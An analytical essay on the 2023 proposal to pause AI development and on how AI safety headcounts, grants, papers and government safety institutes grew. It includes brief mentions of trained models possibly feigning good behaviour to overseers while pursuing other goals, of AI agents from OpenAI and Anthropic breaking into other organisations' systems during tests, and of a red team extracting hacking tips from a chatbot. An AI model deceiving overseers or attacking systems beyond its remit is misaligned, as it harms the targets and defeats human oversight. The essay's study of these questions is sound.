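More effort would not help much if the work got worse. Belrose argues that alignment depends on feedback, which researchers get by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Under the proposed pause, they would have had to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. In her view, when people used clever prompts to get harmful answers from GPT-4, they showed that it could be manipulated, as even well-meaning humans can, and not that it was misaligned.

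Belrose's historical evidence is the period before OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3 in 2020. She calls this the last "pause" in alignment research, because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. According to Belrose, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a leader in theoretical work, has admitted that its efforts failed, and most people now regard a research programme that Stuart Russell began in 2016 as irrelevant to modern AI. She expected another pause to bring a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

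Other participants disputed this history. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of Belrose's examples of outdated theory, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander took the exchange to show that a few of the book's practical speculations had been right but most now seemed out of date.

Even if Belrose is right about the research, the period before 2020 is a weak comparison for the proposed pause. Researchers then had no capable language models, whereas during the pause they would have kept GPT-4 and all weaker models. The advances she lists came from models of that kind. They include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. All of them date from September 2023 or earlier, before laboratories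 had released anything clearly stronger than GPT-4. Such models were evidently useful for research, but her examples don't show how long they would have stayed useful.

How much people thought researchers could still learn from GPT-4 depended on whether they thought it was aligned. Several participants replied to Belrose that training a model to behave well could produce one that says nice things to the people in charge of it while pursuing other goals. If that was possible, researchers would still have a problem to solve after getting a model to behave well. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. That is too few people to settle the matter, and he wanted to see a larger survey.

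Less productive research would still be a gain if it came on top of what people would have done anyway. Suppose GPT-4's successor was 18 months away without the pause and 24 with it. If the six extra months were only half as productive as usual, researchers would still do 21 months' worth of work instead of 18. The pause would leave safety research worse off only if something else also went wrong. For example, if a seventh of the field left when the pause started and didn't return before the successor arrived, the total would fall back to 18. Research during the pause could also do damage. Belrose thinks the theories of the earlier period may already have done so, and been worse than nothing, because they spread misleading ways of thinking among researchers and the public.

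She also thought that safety researchers would need government approval for work that might make AI more capable, which would slow them down as drug regulators slow medical research. This concern applies less to the institute's proposal, which limited only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested that regulators could enforce the limit with a threshold on the computing power used in training, and a researcher examining an existing model would have been well below any such threshold. Approval would matter much more under a general ban on capabilities research because, as Belrose points out, many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful.

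In the 2026 discussion under *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one participant took the other side on feedback, arguing that researchers can keep running experiments during a pause, just not on anything above a fixed level of capability. The participant thought more time with the current model is valuable if an alignment method that works on one model also works on the next, and that otherwise there is little hope with or without a pause.

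In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The participant used this attack to make the question concrete, asking whether researchers could have found a way to prevent it by experimenting only with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The participant didn't know, but thought that if two to five years of such experiments would not have been enough, there was almost no hope of aligning a superintelligence on the first try.

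Methods could also carry over to a slightly stronger model but fail on a much stronger one, and Belrose's case for continuing development depends on something like this. She expects that without a pause, each model will be only modestly more powerful than the last, so developers can use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next. On that view, a pause does harm by widening the gap between the last model researchers understand and the next one. But this is a problem only if AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If developers then had to increase capabilities in small steps, as Carlsmith recommends, researchers could still test their methods on each new model.

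A recent proposal tries to avoid the ceiling. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary on an online forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would let AI progress continue at roughly its historical pace but prohibit rapid acceleration from AI doing AI research, so researchers would keep getting somewhat stronger models to study. Laboratories would also have to publish what they do in their frontier training data centres, including their alignment techniques, which is meant to speed up safety research.

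Publishing methods could make existing researchers more productive without adding anyone to the field. The 2023 letter would have done less for researchers outside the laboratories. Akhil noted that OpenAI had published no technical details about GPT-4. The institute wanted more transparent AI development, but the halt in training would not by itself have given outsiders access to the model they were supposed to study.

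A pause should help most with work that has to happen in sequence. If safety research depends more than capabilities research does on insights that build on one another, then any slowdown that gives both more calendar time favours safety. But six months is a short time for such work. In the toy model described earlier, where some pieces of alignment research take 25 years each, it is 2 percent of the time needed for one piece.

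The advantage also depends on the tools researchers have. If stronger AI would greatly speed up safety research, a pause gives researchers more time but leaves them with slower tools. One participant in the 2026 discussion opposed a pause partly for this reason, arguing that people have a better chance of solving alignment together with AI. Someone who thinks stronger systems are too dangerous to trust with that work will not accept less time in exchange for better tools.

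David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, concluded that nearly all the disagreement in the 2023 debate came from differing predictions rather than differing values. Alexander quotes him as saying that optimists about alignment opposed pausing, and that most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

### Which six months?

Many people thought a pause could help research but that 2023 was the wrong time for it. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before someone builds dangerous AI, when researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on. It would last almost as long as the lead over the nearest dangerous rival, so leaders who were two years ahead of a rival country would pause for just under two years. A leading laboratory could do this alone. OpenAI and others had promised to do so when the time came, though Alexander thought the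 credibility of these promises depended on who had made them. A late pause also does better in Bostrom's timing models, for much the same reason.

It is hard to know when the best time to pause has arrived, and a laboratory that waits for it may train a dangerous model before recognising the danger, and so miss the chance to pause. Alexander says that supporters of the surgical pause would be very conservative about both the starting point and the size of the lead. Even so, he thought the strategy probably counted against a six-month pause beginning in 2023.

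An early pause can also leave less time for later safety research. After it ends, developers may progress faster than they otherwise would have, because chips have improved and investors have more to spend. Suppose developers make up half of a one-year pause this way. Safety researchers gain a year with today's models but lose half a year with later, more capable ones. If a year with the later models is worth twice as much to them, the pause gives them no net benefit.

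More generally, let c be the share of the pause that developers win back, and let v be the value of a later year of safety research compared with a year now. The net gain from a one-year pause, measured in present-day years, is

1 − cv.

A later year might be worth more because more people are working on safety by then, because each of them has better models to study, or both. The Global Priorities Project claimed that some early research is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If that is right, v could be 10, and an early pause would be harmful if developers later made up more than a tenth of the lost time. For recruiting and training, which are worth more when done early, v could be well below 1.

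How much progress developers could recover after a six-month pause depends on what kept growing during it. Belrose notes that the letter did not cover research on new chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years, and she points out that at this rate AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. After six months, the gain would be only about 15 percent. The increase could be much larger if laboratories also kept buying chips; in Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months. During a short pause, limiting data centre construction could therefore do more to prevent a sudden jump than limiting chip design.

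Belrose's own argument also weakens the idea that researchers would have had nothing new to study. She writes that existing models become more powerful as hardware improves, because better hardware makes it practical to let them try many ideas and check their own work. A longer pause would therefore give researchers somewhat more capable systems even if nobody trained a new model.

An early pause might also use up political will. A government that had persuaded companies to stop in 2023, and saw nothing terrible happen when they resumed, could find it harder to ask again when the danger was greater. A voluntary pause would be especially hard to repeat, since companies that had lost money the first time might refuse. The institute expected the opposite, and pointed out in its FAQ that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had already used the letter to urge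 governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI more quickly.

Willingness to slow down grew later. In 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* said that a pause or slowdown had become fairly likely, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. This supports waiting until the danger is easier to see, but it can't show whether a pause in 2023 would have made people less willing to accept another, since the laboratories had never stopped.

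## Researchers, grants and papers after the attention of 2023

No laboratory paused in 2023, so the safety field's growth afterwards is evidence of how attention affects the field without a slowdown. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

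In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Some of these adults were presumably worried about jobs or privacy rather than extinction, but the rise was sudden enough that it makes sense to ask whether safety effort grew faster afterward.

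It is harder to say which event mattered most, since all of them happened within six months. Besides attracting attention, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers stronger models to study and companies products to protect. Either effect could have enlarged the field even if the public had ignored AI.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest head count. Its author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on it. The total was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had counted 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

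The field would have to grow by 40 percent a year to go from 400 to 1,100 in three years, but the author's fitted models give only 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff.

The fitted growth rates are probably too low, because growth looks slower than it was if the early figures are too high. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives every organisation its 2025 staff count in every year since it began, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put DeepMind's safety team at three or four people at the end of 2016. The 2025 analysis also counts about 50 people in the field in 2015. When a LessWrong reader remembered at most 30, the author agreed that the figure was too high.

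The 40 percent is probably too high, because the author included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022. The 2025 tables list about 680 staff at organisations that already existed in 2022, which is 280 more than the author counted that year. Those 280 people either joined later or were already there but not counted. The field grew by 40 percent a year if they all joined later, but only by 17 percent a year, from 680 to about 1,090, if they were all there already.

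Most of this uncertainty concerns non-technical work. The tables list 294 people doing such work at organisations that existed in 2022, while *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) counted 100. Much of the difference seems to come from wider counting. The tables list 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI. They list 20 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, but a reader of the 2022 count had heard that the think tank had well under ten safety researchers. Other differences probably include real growth. Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI progress, had 4 staff in the 2022 count after a correction and has 25 in the 2025 tables.

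The field is also larger than either count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the author had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics do similar work without using the label, and the tables leave out several Chinese groups. He put his own centre's technical staff at 18 rather than 10. If the author missed the same share of people in both years, the growth rate would still be right. But if attention mostly drew in academics who stayed at their universities, a count of people at safety organisations would miss much of the response.

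### Did growth speed up in 2023?

Rapid growth in technical staff began around 2020, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Non-technical growth seems to accelerate around 2023, although a straight line fits the whole period from 2010 well. These curves can show when organisations began but not when they hired, because the analysis counts each organisation at its full size from its first year. An organisation that began in 2016 and doubled its staff in 2024 appears at its doubled size from 2016 onwards.

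Sorting the post's tables by founding year shows more directly what the curves can reveal. The figures below leave out British, American and European Union government bodies.

| Year of founding | Technical organisations | Their staff | Non-technical organisations | Their staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 9 | 86 | 5 | 53 |
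| 2024 | 14 | 82 | 10 | 46 |

Technical research shows no sign of a sudden change in 2023. People started 23 technical organisations in 2021 and 2022, and another 23 in 2023 and 2024. The later ones have fewer staff, but they have had less time to hire. The number of new organisations jumped in 2021, well before ChatGPT, when they included Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.

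A forecast made before the surge in attention supports much the same conclusion. The author's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the 2025 count was 604. But 50 of the extra 120 work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The other 70 could easily come from wider counting, since the tables list 86 more technical staff at organisations that existed in 2022 than the author counted then.

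In non-technical work, the number of new organisations rose from six in 2021 and 2022 to fifteen in 2023 and 2024. Many of the newer ones campaign for restrictions on AI, including PauseAI, with 20 staff, and ControlAI, with 10. The tables list 45 staff at advocacy groups founded in 2023 and 2024, compared with 5 at those founded in the previous two years. Public attention is a plausible cause, because a campaign needs an audience and can start without years of technical training.

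Some of the people who moved into advocacy came from research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. In the tables, its ten technical staff disappear that year and a new advocacy entry with five staff appears. The field's total head count therefore falls by five, but the change in the kind of work matters more. Technical researchers speed up safety progress, whereas advocates make models safer only indirectly, if they lengthen the delay or persuade a government to pay for research.

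### The loss of FTX and the rise in grants

Philanthropy seems at first to show a much clearer response. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, who signed the pause letter, and its total more than doubled between 2022 and 2023. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* also give the amount the fund expected to distribute in each round, so the totals can be compared with the plans. These figures, from the announcements and the fund's 2025 results, cover all causes.

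| Year | Expected beforehand | Announced total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.3 million |

The totals were close to the estimates in 2021 and 2022 but well above them from 2023 on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how a panel of evaluators rates the value of giving each applicant more money, after which Tallinn adjusts the result. So a total far above the estimate suggests that he and the evaluators found more projects worth funding than they had expected. Attention could explain this if it brought in new applicants, but better models to study could also have brought them in.

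About $9.6 million of the 2023 total came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked the fund to include. Without that money, the total still rose by 81 percent. The fall in 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because the fund began making some grants outside these rounds that year.

Another funder disappeared just before the rise. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, began in February 2022 and gave AI safety projects between $20 million and $32 million by August. The exchange went bankrupt in November, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and some recipients had to return their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's increase of about $24 million in 2023 may therefore only have replaced what FTX had provided to the field as a whole.

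The timing makes it hard to measure the effect of attention. Tallinn might have given more in 2023 only because good projects had lost their funding. The field might also have shrunk after FTX collapsed if it hadn't received the new attention. In that case, the attention had a real effect even if the growth rate stayed the same. Tallinn had also funded safety work for years and helped raise the alarm, so the publicity can hardly have introduced him to the problem.

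Grants from the field's largest funder did not rise to a new level in 2023 either. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, after about $82 million in 2021. Its annual totals vary a lot because it records the full amount of a grant in the year it is made. One 2021 grant, for $11 million, was meant to last five years. Even so, a sudden response to ChatGPT or the open letters should have been visible in the 2023 total, and there was no sign of one.

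The big increase in funding came later. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). These categories are broader than those behind the $46 million for 2023, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 is uncertain. The figures from 2024 on are comparable, with commitments doubling in 2025 and expected to almost triple in 2026.

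Attention in 2023 may have contributed to this, but it can't explain why the steepest rise came three years later, when AI had advanced a great deal. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack might have hastened some of the grants, although commitments had already doubled the year before.

New donors also joined. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million across all causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. That was more than twice as much as the year before. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, also more than double its 2024 total, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Even so, most of this money depends on the decisions of a few people, which can change with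 a donor's fortune or opinions as well as with public concern.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also seems to have become more focused on AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86 percent of its 2025 money went to AI, and the author's impression is that the fund used to support a wider range of causes, including preventing nuclear war. To the extent that this shift happened, AI safety gained money that other fields lost. Before its 2026 round, the fund announced that it expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million that year.

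### Money for policy and money for interpretability

Grants for AI governance were already growing fast before 2023. Recorded grants rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. The 2023 increase was the largest in dollars but proportionally smaller than the one in 2022, when the total nearly tripled. If attention had been the main cause, most of the acceleration should have come after ChatGPT.

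Some of the money did change direction along with public debate. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the largest awards to individual organisations were about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All three are non-technical organisations in the head count. MATS, which trains new technical researchers, received $289,000. Most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's award depended on other donors matching it.

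Grants are a poor measure of technical effort. In interpretability, for example, recorded grants specifically for the field total only about $1 million, yet the number of preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Much of the work takes place inside companies. The 2025 head count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, under interpretability, and 29 at Goodfire, the largest of the technical organisations that began in 2024. Goodfire, a start-up, raised $50 million from investors who expect to profit from its sales of tools for explaining what models do.

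Investors have also put money into companies that protect AI products from hackers and misuse. Public alarm may help these companies find customers, but so does the spread of AI through ordinary business. Even if nobody worried about extinction, a bank with a chatbot on its website would need to stop it from leaking account details.

Almost all recorded grants for testing dangerous capabilities date from 2024 and 2025. Governments provided most of that money, so it is more likely to be a delayed response to the politics of 2023.

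### A sharper break in published papers

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that the yearly number of AI safety articles grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, or about 33 percent a year on average, with an especially big jump in 2023. ETO counted some 45,000 safety articles over the six years, but safety was still only about 2 percent of all AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

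The count covers far more than research on catastrophe. ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles by mistake. A few hundred people at specialist organisations could not have written the roughly 45,000 articles, so most must be by researchers who would not describe themselves as part of that small field.

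A narrower search gives similar results and continues past 2023. The number of papers on the preprint server arXiv that match a set of phrases specific to AI safety rose from 351 in 2021 to 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Annual growth was 22 percent before ChatGPT, 108 percent in the year after its release and 146 percent in the following year.

The number of papers therefore shows a break in trend that the head count doesn't. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose about ninefold, while the number of people at safety organisations rose by a factor of 2.75 at most. Some of the difference must come from researchers elsewhere who started working on safety, which would be new effort. Some is probably existing work under a new label. A computer scientist who studied how to make image classifiers robust in 2021 might have done similar work on chatbots in 2024 and called it AI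 safety because readers and reviewers now knew the term.

The papers also can't show whether these researchers were responding to the public debate or to the models. Language models that anyone could use arrived at the same time as the publicity, and they allowed experiments that had previously required a job at a laboratory. Commercial use greatly increased at least one kind of research. There were 43 preprints on training models with human feedback and closely related methods in 2022, and 1,777 by 2025, because these methods had become standard for making commercial chatbots behave as users want. Safety researchers had helped develop training with human feedback, but most of the later papers could have been written without any concern about catastrophe.

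### How long it takes to train researchers

The 2025 head count may have come too early to include most of the people inspired by the events of 2023. An earlier wave of attention gives some idea of the delay. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when the two main organisations together spent $1.75 million. The Center for Effective Altruism estimated total spending of $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, so spending roughly doubled each year.

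A large part of the 2016 growth came from grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. Because university administrations take months to process grant money, the estimate assumes that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. As the projects finished in 2017, about three years after the book, their newly trained staff could join larger research centres. If the same interval applied after 2023, newly trained researchers would have started to arrive in 2026, after the head count.

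Some money was just as slow to arrive this time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund distributed its first $4 million in November 2024 and another $5.2 million in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions more than 100 proposals for the later grants.

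Training programmes had more applicants than places well before that. In summer 2023, MATS had 460 applicants and accepted about 60. One round can't show how much applications had risen, but it shows that a lack of interest didn't limit the number of trainees. A lack of money probably didn't either, since the round cost less than $1 million. Experienced researchers who can supervise beginners were harder to find, and publicity doesn't produce them quickly. With more supervisors before 2023, the field could have made much better use of the attention.

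Companies can respond sooner, by moving staff and computing power they already have, but they can reverse those moves just as easily. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left.

### Safety growth against capability growth

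Safety research can grow steadily and still fall further behind if work on making AI more powerful grows faster. According to figures a reader quoted in the LessWrong comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the number of machine learning papers doubles roughly every two years. The reader guessed that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. OpenAI's staff includes salespeople, lawyers and some safety researchers, so its tenfold growth is only loosely related to the growth in capability research.

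If the reader is right and technical safety staff grow by 21 percent a year, as in the fitted curve, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would halve in roughly five to ten years. If safety staff grow by 40 percent a year, the upper estimate, the ratio would hold steady or improve. The comparison therefore depends, like the growth rate itself, on how widely safety researchers are counted. The growth rates for papers were closer. A doubling every two years is 41 percent a year, compared with the 33 percent that ETO's figures imply for safety papers between 2018 and 2023.

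It is much clearer that safety research was far smaller than AI development. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, more than a hundred times what the two largest safety funders together gave that year (about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund). The companies' own safety teams were also small. In March 2026, Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The 2025 tables list only 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together, although readers thought some of these figures were too low.

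Philanthropic funding is now growing faster than any of these estimates for capability staff. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 come to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 people in that year's head count, and its planned commitments for 2026 to more than $900,000 each. Some of this money will be spent over several years, and some will pay for computing power or for people outside the count. But if the number of experienced researchers grows much more slowly than the budget, funders will partly be bidding against one another for the same people. Something like this happened in 2016, when several leading researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Spending rose because the companies paid far more, but the Center for Effective Altruism thought the effect on research output might have been smaller.

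## The government safety institutes founded from 2023

Governments can pay for safety work that no donor or laboratory would have funded. Britain and the United States did this after AI safety drew attention in 2023, by funding institutes that test frontier models and study their risks. By early 2025 politicians had lost much of their interest in AI safety, while AI development continued as before. The institutes are therefore a test of whether safety effort prompted by public attention lasts after politicians lose interest.

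### How ministers came to pay for safety

The first British funding was only partly for safety. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made the taskforce responsible for accelerating Britain's capability in this technology. *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes plans for "sovereign" British models to rival ChatGPT, with trials in public services within six months.

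Safety became more prominent over the following months. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origins to this meeting. Sunak recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He then chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still put economic growth and better public services first, but added that the country owed it to its children to develop AI safely.

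In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary called this a more permanent structure (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, but the taskforce's work on British AI capability and public-sector uses stayed in the technology department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The £100 million therefore overstates the new safety effort.

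Ministers said they were responding to progress in AI. The foreword to the technology department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) calls the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". Paul Scully, a junior minister, stressed the unprecedented speed of development in a statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 9th November 2023*, 2023). Neither explanation includes any role for open letters or opinion polls. Politicians like to present their decisions as responses to facts rather than pressure, so campaigners may have mattered more than this suggests. But concern seems to have led to funding quite directly. A few developers told the prime minister that their own technology had surprised them, and he already had £100 million, part of which he could redirect.

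President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety two days before the Bletchley summit. His administration set up a US AI Safety Institute that same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. The leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

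Other governments followed with their own institutes, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to link them in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. A government could belong without much of an institute. Australia, a founding member, opened its own centre only in 2026, after the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had gone there to meet government leaders. So the British example was still prompting new safety work abroad long after the politics had changed.

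### The new names of 2025

President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. At the next AI summit, in Paris that February, his vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Within days, Britain had renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

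Britain narrowed its institute's remit when it changed the name. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. That is a loss to anyone worried about unfair algorithms, but it did little to reduce efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

The AI Security Institute also kept growing. An early description, still on its website in February 2026, lists just over 30 technical staff. The 2025 head count of the safety field listed 50, and by June 2026 the institute reported more than 100. The Star gives roughly 100 employees of all kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own figure, but the institute had grown a lot by either count. The institute's budget was £66 million a year, about $88 million, more than the two largest philanthropic funders of AI safety together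 gave in 2023.

The UK institute's support for alignment research grew after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. In 2024 its main funding scheme for outside researchers was for systemic safety, meaning how society as a whole copes with AI. That scheme had a budget of £8.5 million, with £4 million for about 20 projects in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The later Alignment Project is much bigger. By February 2026 it had £27 million from the institute and its partners and was funding 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each if all the money goes to them.

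These grants differ from most of the institute's own work, which is testing how dangerous models are. In Bostrom's timing model, good tests can bring a launch forward or delay it, but the British institute has no power to do either. Its tests make models safer only if the companies act on the results. Its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team's leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

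Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute for 2026, the same as in 2024. The renamed centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, but it also began to assess Chinese models as competitors to American ones. Its first director left in February 2025. ABC News reports that the government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

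A constant budget also buys less over time if the work gets more expensive. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities and that the most informative ones may be costly, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The British institute's top salary and pension together come to about £167,000 a year. At that rate, the American centre's whole budget would pay for about 45 people and leave nothing for computing power.

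### Budgets and mandates after the incidents of 2026

Attention returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The two governments reacted very differently.

In October the British government announced another £120 million for its institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify how many years the money covers. Added to the existing £66 million a year, it would raise the annual budget by 45 percent if spread over four years and almost double it if spread over two.

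The rest of the package is harder to classify. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million, of which the institute receives less than 30 percent. A further £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £130 million pays for AI tools that find software flaws and defend against hackers. This spending could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it won't make the model safer. A new unit for investigating incidents with rogue AI agents is closer to safety work in the narrow sense. It gets £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

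The incidents seem to have contributed to the increase in funding, but some increase was probably coming anyway. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says that the incidents had put governments under pressure to act, and a unit for rogue agents would have been an odd thing to fund a year earlier. But techUK had already asked for more money for the institute in its submission before the budget. By August, the institute also expected its cyber team to have to do faster and more complex work over the next twelve months, according to its job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

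Attention to AI coincided with a slowdown in these months, because OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. But the ministers' published reasons for the new money were cyberattacks, biological threats and dependence on foreign technology. None of them argued that a pause had given Britain time for research that it should now use. Alarm seems to have prompted the new money, which would probably have come even if the laboratories had not slowed down.

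The incidents led to new structures in Washington, but no new money for the centre by late 2026. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and companies' reporting of breaches among the force's subjects. An order from late September had already required agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre soon got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

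The White House also took more control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. According to the same report, this shift began in about April, when the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. That was three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the original reason. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, some critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings that were awkward for the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

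Congress was more generous in principle. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

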